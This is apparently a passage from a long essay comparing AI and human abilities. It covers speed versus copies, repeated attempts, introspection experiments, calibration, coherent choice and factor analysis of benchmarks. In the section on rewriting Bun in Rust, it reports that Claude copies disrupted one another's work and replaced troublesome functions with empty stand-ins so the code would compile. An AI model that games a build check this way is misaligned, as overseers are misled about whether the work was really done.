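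Much faster machines may be possible. An engineer who commented on the clock-speed essay proposed giving every connection in the network its own circuit, so that no part of the chip has to wait. He calculated that such a machine, which nobody has built, might run a million times as fast as the brain. But a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another reader objected that signals take time to cross such a large machine, even at the speed of light, and the engineer replied that it could consist of thousands of separate chips. *Human-level is not the limit* notes that doing the same computation in a millionth of the time takes a million times the computing power.

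### Faster thinkers and more thinkers

If speed and copies both use up computing power, it matters which of them gets more done. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that research output grows as the square root of the number of workers. A hundred workers then produce ten times as much as one, because they repeat each other's work and spend time keeping each other informed. Suppose also that output rises in direct proportion to the speed at which everybody works. The same thousandfold increase in computing power could then buy any of these:

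| Copies | Speed of each | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Normal | 32 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 316 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

On these assumptions, one set of workers at 1,000 times the speed produces about 32 times as much as 1,000 sets at normal speed. Economists' models of research include a parameter for duplicated effort, and the square root is only one possible value. The comparison also assumes that every part of the job speeds up. If an experiment takes a week regardless of how fast the researcher thinks, a faster researcher spends most of that week waiting.

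Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives another reason why extra workers help less than extra speed. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* processors and the rest has to be done in order, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. If 95 per cent of the job is divisible, 1,000 processors finish it only about 20 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. Sotala notes the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people often use extra processors to tackle a bigger problem rather than to finish the old one sooner, and that the added work is divisible.

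*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything at least as well as a comparable collective. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The summary considers diversity a possible exception, since people in a group know different things and try different approaches, but adds that one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. The exception is weaker still for AI, because a thousand copies of one model have the same knowledge and much the same blind spots, so they may repeat each other's work more than a thousand different people would.

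In the discussion below the summary, one reader claims that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community can't absorb most of what they write. Another, who worked on graphene, replies that the easy experiments in his field are gone, and doubts that science would keep up its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s. Even if the first reader is right about people, the same limit may not apply to machines, which can read far more of one another's work.

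With current chips, it is easier to run more copies of an AI than to make each copy faster. A chip can generate one token for each of many requests in the time it needs for a single token, but it can't start the next token of an answer until it has finished the previous one. Adding copies is therefore the cheapest way for AI companies to expand their AI workforce, but under the square-root assumption it also gains them the least.

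### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues that thinking faster doesn't help a mind that could never do the task. His example, adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he disputes the belief that faster chips will take them there and far beyond. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, among other things, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace those.

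Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker scores higher. He adds that an Intel 286, a 1980s computer chip, is too slow to recognise live speech but would manage it at a higher speed. He also notes that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and suggests that it might then learn to play a decent game of chess.

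The first two replies are correct but don't answer the objection. A time limit matters only for questions the person could eventually have answered, and a faster chip recognises speech only if someone has already written a program to do it, so neither case is like the dog's. The reply about training does address the dog, but it is a guess. Yampolskiy more or less concedes this when he says that only an experiment on an accurate digital dog could settle the matter.

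*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better answer, which is that the mind on the fast computer might be an emulation of a human brain. Bostrom's speed superintelligence has human abilities from the start, so a dog is the wrong comparison. A competent mathematician who did a thousand years of work in one year would be superhuman by any ordinary standard, even if each thought was one that a person could have had.

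The objection is stronger against AI systems with uneven abilities. System A, the savant in the earlier comparison, scored 9 for speed and 2 for planning. Raising its speed to 10 would not improve its planning unless it could use the extra steps to plan better.

### Longer thinking and repeated attempts

Unlike a dog, a chess program has a way to use extra thinking time. It searches through possible moves and replies, so each extra second lets it look a little further ahead. One contributor to the discussion of clock speeds recalls that in 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer could play as well as the best humans, but only with vastly more time to think than they had. IBM's Deep Blue reached a similar standard at normal playing speed because it ran on a supercomputer.

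Language models can use extra steps in two main ways. A "reasoning" model writes out its working before it answers, so it has a chance to notice a mistake and change course. A user can also have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. The effect of repeated attempts is easier to calculate.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 40 of them a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at each attempt, on 30 it has a 5 per cent chance, and on the other 30 it has no chance at all. Suppose too that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a correct solution. The expected number of problems solved is then:

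| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

The first ten attempts more than double the score. The next 90 solve 18 more problems, nearly all of them hard, and after that the score stops rising. More attempts can't help the model with the last 30 problems, just as faster thinking wouldn't help Walsh's dog.

The published scores for Codex-Spark don't show how close it is to that position. If it had an independent 58.4 per cent chance on every task, two attempts at each would solve 83 per cent of the tasks, more than the larger model solves in one. If it always solved the same 58.4 per cent and always failed the rest, more attempts would add nothing. Both cases give the same average score, and the truth is probably between them. A fast, weaker model can therefore replace a slow, stronger one only where its failures are partly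 random.

The calculation also depends on being able to recognise success. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, so a user can throw away 99 failures and keep the one attempt that worked. Picking the best of 100 business strategies is much harder. Without such a check, people sometimes take the model's most frequent answer. That works if the most frequent answer is correct, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, more attempts only make the wrong answer look more certain.

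A single long attempt can succeed where many short ones fail because later steps build on earlier ones, but it can also go further and further off course. The engineer who proposed the dedicated circuits thought extra speed would be useless to the models of the time, since they would be deeply wrong or stuck in a loop within a few minutes. By 2026, models could keep a project going for much longer, with people and other copies checking their work.

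### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project in unusual detail. Bun is software that runs JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used copies of Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. He reports that the work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is about 33 times as long. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he is reporting on his employer's product.

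He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the reasoning behind it, so that they would not simply accept the writer's view. Another copy made the corrections.

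Sotala hoped that copies with the same goals might co-operate perfectly, but these copies did not. About two minutes after they started on the full set of files, they began running commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later he asked them to get the code to compile (convert into a runnable program). They replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, so he changed the instructions again. He spent most of the 11 days reading output, looking for such problems and adjusting the process.

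Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. According to the project's log, the copies added more than 750,000 lines on 4 May, the first day, but when they had translated everything, none of it worked. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by failures in 972 test files. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times during testing.

The job suited a large number of copies unusually well. The old program showed what the new one should do in almost every case, and different copies could work on different files. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on either version, so the copies could check their own repairs. Researchers trying to invent a better AI system have no finished version to translate.

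Willison (2026), a software developer, independently confirmed part of this account. He found that the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer contained an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. That is good evidence that the translation is in everyday use, but it doesn't confirm the cost or the time saved.

Sumner merged the new code once it had passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports. Users and developers have since found 19 new faults, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, the old code carried out a necessary step inside a check. Rust is designed to remove that kind of check from the finished product, and the step was removed with it, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but failed in the version users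 received.

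## Introspection and rationality

Two of the advantages on Sotala's list, self-editing and freedom from human biases, would improve an AI's thinking itself. Self-editing depends on introspection, a word with several meanings, and freedom from biases is a matter of rationality.

### Three meanings of introspection

Introspection can mean self-knowledge, a system's ability to report its own states correctly, such as what it is thinking about or how sure it is. It can also mean legibility, how easily any investigator can find out how the system works by looking inside it, or editability, the system's ability to change itself for the better.

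Awareness of one's own states, knowledge of the mechanisms behind them, and the ability to improve oneself often occur separately. Someone with a toothache knows that her tooth hurts without knowing which neurons are firing. An engineer can trace every circuit in a pocket calculator, even though the calculator has no self-knowledge. Anyone who learns a language changes their own brain usefully without seeing any of its cells.

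Early writers on superintelligence expected machines to gain a great deal from being able to both inspect and edit themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, argued in 2008 that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, whereas people can only add knowledge to a brain whose basic design stays the same. That same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system would have a reason to improve itself whatever its goal, since a better version would be more likely to achieve it. A program, unlike a brain, can copy itself, alter the copy, test it, and delete it if the change was a mistake.

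The argument suits a program that people wrote line by line. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of weights, which are numbers that training sets automatically. Anybody who has the file can read the weights, but it contains no notes on what any of them does. At one weight a second, reading a model with 32 billion weights would take about a thousand years. The model uses its weights to calculate answers, but they are not part of its input, so it would have to open the file to inspect them, as it would for any other model.

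This objection counts more against an AI's ability to understand its own workings than against its ability to change them. Developers improve models by training, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and they don't need to know what each weight means. Weights can also be copied and tested as easily as code. But an AI that doesn't understand its weights can't redesign itself deliberately, the way an engineer who understands a machine can replace a weak part. Logic also limits what a system can prove about its successor, even when its code is perfectly legible, but today's models are far from that legible.

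### Models that predict themselves

Self-knowledge is the hardest of the three to test. Language models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a model can give a convincing description of its own thoughts whether or not it has any access to them.

An early test, reported in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model was using information missing from the records. However, the researchers had to train the models for the task first. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also point out that two models with different training differ in many ways, and that those differences could explain the first model's advantage without any introspection.

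The result also has a more modest explanation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that the model may be simulating its own answer. Someone who wonders whether she would accept a second slice of cake can imagine the offer and see what she feels like saying. She then knows something about herself that a stranger doesn't, but she hasn't observed how she decides.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that tested whether models can access their own internal activity. The models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from that activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well, so the models could have worked out the labels from the text. When the team shuffled the labels behind one test so they no longer matched the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

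Newer tests try to rule out such shortcuts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a benchmark that aims to separate what a model knows about itself from what an outsider could infer. Leading models show some private access to their own tendencies, but models that do well on one task don't reliably do well on another.

### Planting a thought

A cleaner test is to change something inside the model and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. While a model reads, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it is processing. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for dust. He then told the model that a researcher might plant a thought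 in its mind, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without a thought to detect, it never claimed to detect one. It reported the thought before writing the word, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The same patterns didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

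The model failed on most trials. After Lindsey planted the idea of the ocean, it denied noticing a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. It gave answers that suggested real awareness on 2 of 50 trials when asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual.

The experiment provides evidence that the model meets three of Lindsey's four requirements for introspection: its report is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does so through the model's internals rather than its earlier output. The fourth requirement is that the model represent the fact that it is having the thought, rather than merely being inclined to say the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this requirement, and most of the later dispute is about it.

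In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models often detected that a concept had been injected, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials, but they were much worse at naming the concept. At the best injection point, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injected concepts, but its best rate for naming them was 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". A model with partial access to the injected concept should make errors related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". These models seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what the concept is.

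Some of the "detections" may not be real either. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen, in the same altered state, whether it felt as though it had hands, and at one setting it answered yes 29 per cent of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often, so there is probably still a real effect, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these trials as planted thoughts too. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when offered a separate answer for manipulation through the text, so their reports of planted thoughts don't show that they recognized them as such. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude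 models. In a related experiment, those models did better than chance when they had to copy out a sentence and separately report a thought planted while they read it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show how easy one version of the task can be. They altered an open model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's later activations.

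| Stage of the 32-billion-weight model | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was present almost from the start, and the model learned to report it later. Even before training, with random weights, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time. An alteration of this size is easy to detect, so reporting it doesn't imply that the model can observe the rest of its own thinking. The model's accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. It dropped to 38 per cent when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations a few layers further into the released model.

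Training can greatly improve this kind of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a small amount of extra training raised detection of planted thoughts to as much as 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms, on concepts new to the model. Macar explains in a summary that models trained only to predict text can't do the detection task at all, and that the ability appears when developers train them to be assistants. Developers can therefore add some self-knowledge through training, but training a model on one task may improve its self-knowledge only for that task.

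### The part of a model that it can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), published by a team at Anthropic in July 2026, connects self-knowledge with legibility. The team looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would alter the chance of the model using that word, either immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern for each word, and they used the name "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these patterns can describe.

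In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the model's internal pattern for "soccer" was strong. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, yet it has most of the influence on what the model reports. To show this, the team split the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then repeated the swapping test on each part at equal strength. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. They found a similar contrast in a version of Lindsey's experiment in which they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected something. That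 version therefore tested whether the model could name a thought, not whether it noticed one.

Most of the model's processing never reaches its J-space. If the J-space pattern for "Spanish" is replaced with the one for "French" when the model is given a Spanish passage, the model says, when asked, that the passage is in French, but it keeps writing in Spanish. The model therefore uses different information to report the language than it uses to write in it.

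*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects comments on the study that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, and their colleagues mention earlier research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. They see a similar gap in people, who make up reasons for their choices and will even defend a choice they never made. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, also contributes a commentary, and writes that he has reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure of the finer details, and expects the method to miss some concepts and report others that are not there.

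Machines have no clear lead over people in self-knowledge, and the planted-thought results suggest that they may be well behind. A direct comparison is impossible because nobody can plant the idea of dust in a person's brain and then ask them about it. Machines are far easier to inspect than brains, since researchers can read some of what a running model represents, alter it and see what changes, although most of the model's activity remains unexplained.

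Gurnee and colleagues also used this understanding to change a model's behaviour. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the same patterns it uses to speak, training what it *would* say might change how it thinks. So they trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved on tasks that nobody interrupted, and removing the new patterns largely undid the improvement. Yudkowsky had this kind of deliberate change in mind, except that people designed this one, and it improved the model's conduct rather than its ability to do research.

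### Calibrated beliefs

Rationality has two parts, one concerning beliefs and the other concerning choices. A rational agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it gives each of many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen.

A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

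| | Forecasts | Outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for every event | 50 of the 100 happen | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% for 50 events, 10% for the rest | 45 of the first group happen, and 5 of the second | 0.09 |
| Cat | 100% for Ben's first group, 0% for the rest | The same as for Ben | 0.10 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but what she says is uninformative. Ben is calibrated and well informed. Cat knows as much as Ben but is overconfident, which hurts her only a little here. If she bet her savings on something she was certain of, she would have a one in ten chance of losing everything.

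Forecasting tournaments test calibration and knowledge together, on questions whose answers don't exist yet, so no model can have been trained on them. AI has improved at them quickly. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth.

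In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, suggested that AI had reached parity with the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, points out that parity here means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It describes the recent tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

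Stories of trading profits are weaker evidence. One developer at an AI forecasting firm reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough people making risky bets, someone will get a return like that by luck.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI forecasters generally have worse judgement than humans and make up for it with research. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take the author a week. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the winning systems usually consist of a general model inside a program their developers wrote to lead it through a long series of research steps. The tournaments therefore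 partly measure speed and scale, and a person with a large staff and a week for each question might still forecast better than the AI.

AI is further behind on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the same blog, reports that models did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think that AI has improved since but is still worse than the best people. These questions matter most for decisions. A laboratory choosing between two experiments needs to know what would happen if it ran each one, and a system that excels at forecasting elections may not help with that.

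The best AI systems are about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions and far better than everyone else, but they are probably still behind on conditional questions.

### Coherent choices

The second part of rationality is coherence, which requires that an agent's choices be consistent with one another. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. An agent that breaks this rule can lose money without getting anything in return.

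Suppose a company's AI agent buys laptops using a rule that sounds sensible. If two laptops differ in price by less than £100, it picks the one with more memory. Otherwise, it picks the cheaper one.

| Laptop | Price | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| X | £800 | 8 GB |
| Y | £880 | 16 GB |
| Z | £960 | 32 GB |

The agent prefers laptop Y to laptop X because Y has more memory for £80 extra, and prefers Z to Y for the same reason. But it prefers X to Z because X is £160 cheaper. A dealer who noticed this could offer to exchange any laptop for another at the difference in price plus a £5 fee. The agent would swap X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X. It would then have its original laptop and £15 less, and would be willing to make the same trades again.

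The danger is easy to exaggerate, because a real agent might remember the earlier swaps and stop, and most dealers don't know its preferences. Coherence also doesn't guarantee good sense, since an agent that always preferred the worst laptop would be coherent. But every copy of an agent shares its weakness, so anyone who discovers it can use it against all of them.

Researchers have tested language models for the inconsistencies and biases that psychologists find in people. Some of these biases arise when a quick intuition overrides a calculation. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10p, although the answer is 5p. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that larger early language models gave the intuitive wrong answer to such questions more often than smaller ones, because they were capable enough to arrive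 at it. The first ChatGPT models mostly avoided that answer.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that several models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so they gave opposite advice when the researchers reworded a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The evidence suggested that these biases came from the training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot, so a machine can be free of many human biases and still have some that people lack.

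In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they preferred in many pairs, then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. Such a scale fit the answers of more capable models better, and those models had fewer circular preferences. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries well above lives in others.

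Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell replied in the same year that results like these depend on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had required a choice between two options, and when GPT-4o could also say that the two were equal, much of its apparent ranking of lives disappeared. Averaging over both orders of the options also makes a model that always picks the first one seem exactly indifferent, and indifference is coherent. The method can therefore mistake sensitivity to irrelevant details for a lack of preference.

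The finding that coherence rises with ability may well hold despite these objections, since it covers many models and many kinds of outcome. But the scale measures a model's average answers, and the laptop dealer exploits individual ones. It also measures what models say they prefer, and an agent with money to spend can act differently. The evidence doesn't show that machines choose more coherently than people.

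### Whether rationality is a separate dimension

Several results suggest that rationality is simply a product of general ability and improves on its own as models get better. If so, there is no reason to count it separately. The bat-and-ball error faded in more capable models, circular preferences became rarer, and much of the progress in forecasting came from the same larger models that drive progress elsewhere. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

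The best evidence against this comes from comparing GPT-4 before and after the training that made it a useful assistant. OpenAI's technical report on the model (2023) showed that it was well calibrated on a set of exam questions when it had only learned to predict text. After the assistant training, its confidence matched its accuracy much less well. Its knowledge hadn't declined to the same degree, so calibration had changed largely independently of knowledge. The stronger preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found also seems to come from this kind of training.

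In people, too, rationality is partly independent of intelligence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests miss much of what makes someone rational. Clever people are better at avoiding errors like the common one on the bat-and-ball problem, but they are hardly less likely than others to judge evidence by whether it supports their own side.

Rationality is therefore best treated as a separate dimension that usually rises with ability, though training can push it in either direction. This gives machines an advantage over the clever people Stanovich describes. A developer who finds that a model is overconfident can measure the error on thousands of questions and train it away, and every copy of the new model then has the correction. This works when the answers eventually become known, as in forecasting tournaments. It is much harder for judgements such as which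 line of research to abandon, because nobody finds out what the abandoned work would have produced.

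## Whether the advantages arrive together in tested AI systems

A machine can be fast, easy to copy and well calibrated but still bad at something important. How likely AI is to pass people on everything depends partly on whether a lead on one dimension makes a lead on the others more likely.

Suppose that a future system has a 90 per cent chance of passing people on each of 20 dimensions. Its chance of passing them on all 20 depends on how closely the dimensions are linked:

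| Link between the dimensions | Chance of passing people on all 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A correlation of 0.7 between every pair | About 61% |
| Perfect | 90% |

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps predict the other. The first figure in the table is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times. The second figure assumes that our uncertainty about each dimension follows a bell curve.

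Correlation between dimensions matters less if a system is far behind people on one of them. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing people on each of 19 dimensions but only a 10 per cent chance on the last, its chance of passing them on all 20 can't be above 10 per cent, however strong the correlation. So we need to know both how strongly abilities are correlated in AI systems and how far behind people the weakest ones are.

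### Looking for a common factor

Psychologists found the general factor in people with a technique called factor analysis, and researchers have since applied it to language models. It has four steps:

1. Give many models the same tests, and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates.
3. Find the hidden quantity, or factor, that best accounts for those correlations. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the factor.
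4. Subtract the factor's effect. If the remaining scores still correlate, look for another factor.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor explains. The factor explains 81 per cent of the variation for a test with a loading of 0.9, and 25 per cent for one with a loading of 0.5. The average of these shares over all the tests is the "variance explained". A related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The two techniques give roughly similar percentages, but the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

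The early studies of language models were *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

| | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
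|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by the first three |

The three factors in the smallest study were comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which suggests that a change can improve one ability while harming another. However, the study covered only 29 models, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

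The one-factor and three-factor results conflict less than they seem to. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so a general factor could underlie them, as it does in people. The *ADELE technical blog* uses these studies to illustrate a more basic problem with factor analysis, which needs a set of tests broad enough to cover all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

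The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found was stronger than the human one, which usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck has little effect on its score. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six tests with the fewest questions. All 12 tests also used text, and none measured spatial ability, so they had more in common than the parts of a full human IQ test.

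A factor is more convincing if it can predict something new. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how scores on simple tests relate to performance on longer tasks that require a series of actions. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on the longer tasks from its simple test scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), such predictions are more accurate than those based on a model's size and the computing power used to train it.

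### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has found the same pattern in newer and harder benchmarks (standard tests for AI). The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's skill at one kind of task is therefore a fairly reliable sign of its skill at another.

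Because the benchmark results agree so well, Epoch combines them into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty should score close to zero, and a model far above it should score close to the maximum. When a model is near that difficulty, a small improvement in the model raises its score a lot. Epoch can therefore use the index to compare an old model with a new one even if the tests that challenged the old one are now too easy to be useful.

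GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126 on the index. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 153 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162, with a margin of error of about three points. Equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index is good evidence that one model is ahead of another, but weaker evidence of how far ahead it is.

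Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the index leaves out. The first component of the scores captures about half the variance, and most of the others are no larger than those in random data. The second component is borderline by that comparison. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models are at one end and GPT-5 at the other, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the resulting models were not exceptional at mathematics.

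The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Machines could still surpass people on every dimension in that world, but developers would have to improve each ability separately.

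### Shared causes

Suppose someone tests the vocabulary and long jump of children aged 5 to 15. The two scores will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Among children who are all exactly ten, most of the correlation will disappear, because it came from age and not from a single ability behind both.

Newer language models are generally trained with more computing power and better methods, and most models learn from much the same text. Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations it finds between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models released that far apart in the same order. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute raises the first component by about the same amount.

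A shared cause can still be useful for forecasting. If compute keeps growing and developers keep training models on a wide range of material, most abilities should keep rising together. But the correlation describes models trained this way, and a company that trained a model mainly on mathematics could produce a very different profile of abilities.

A common factor also can't tell us how close models are to people, as these invented scores illustrate:

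| | Vocabulary | Finding a way through mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 20 |
| Average person | 70 | 80 |

Vocabulary and maze scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, but Model 3 is 20 points ahead of the average person on vocabulary and 60 points behind on mazes. Factor analysis uses only how scores vary between models, so it would give the same result if every maze score were 50 points higher. If each new model gained another 5 points on mazes, it would take 12 more models to match the average person.

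### Profiles of ability

To find out where AI is ahead or behind, researchers have to measure each ability separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a way to do this without comparing models with one another. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. The team could estimate a model's level on each ability from how its success declines as the demands rise.

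Their example of using a profile is a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, given a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, but the system will probably fail because the task needs far more of the second ability than the system has.
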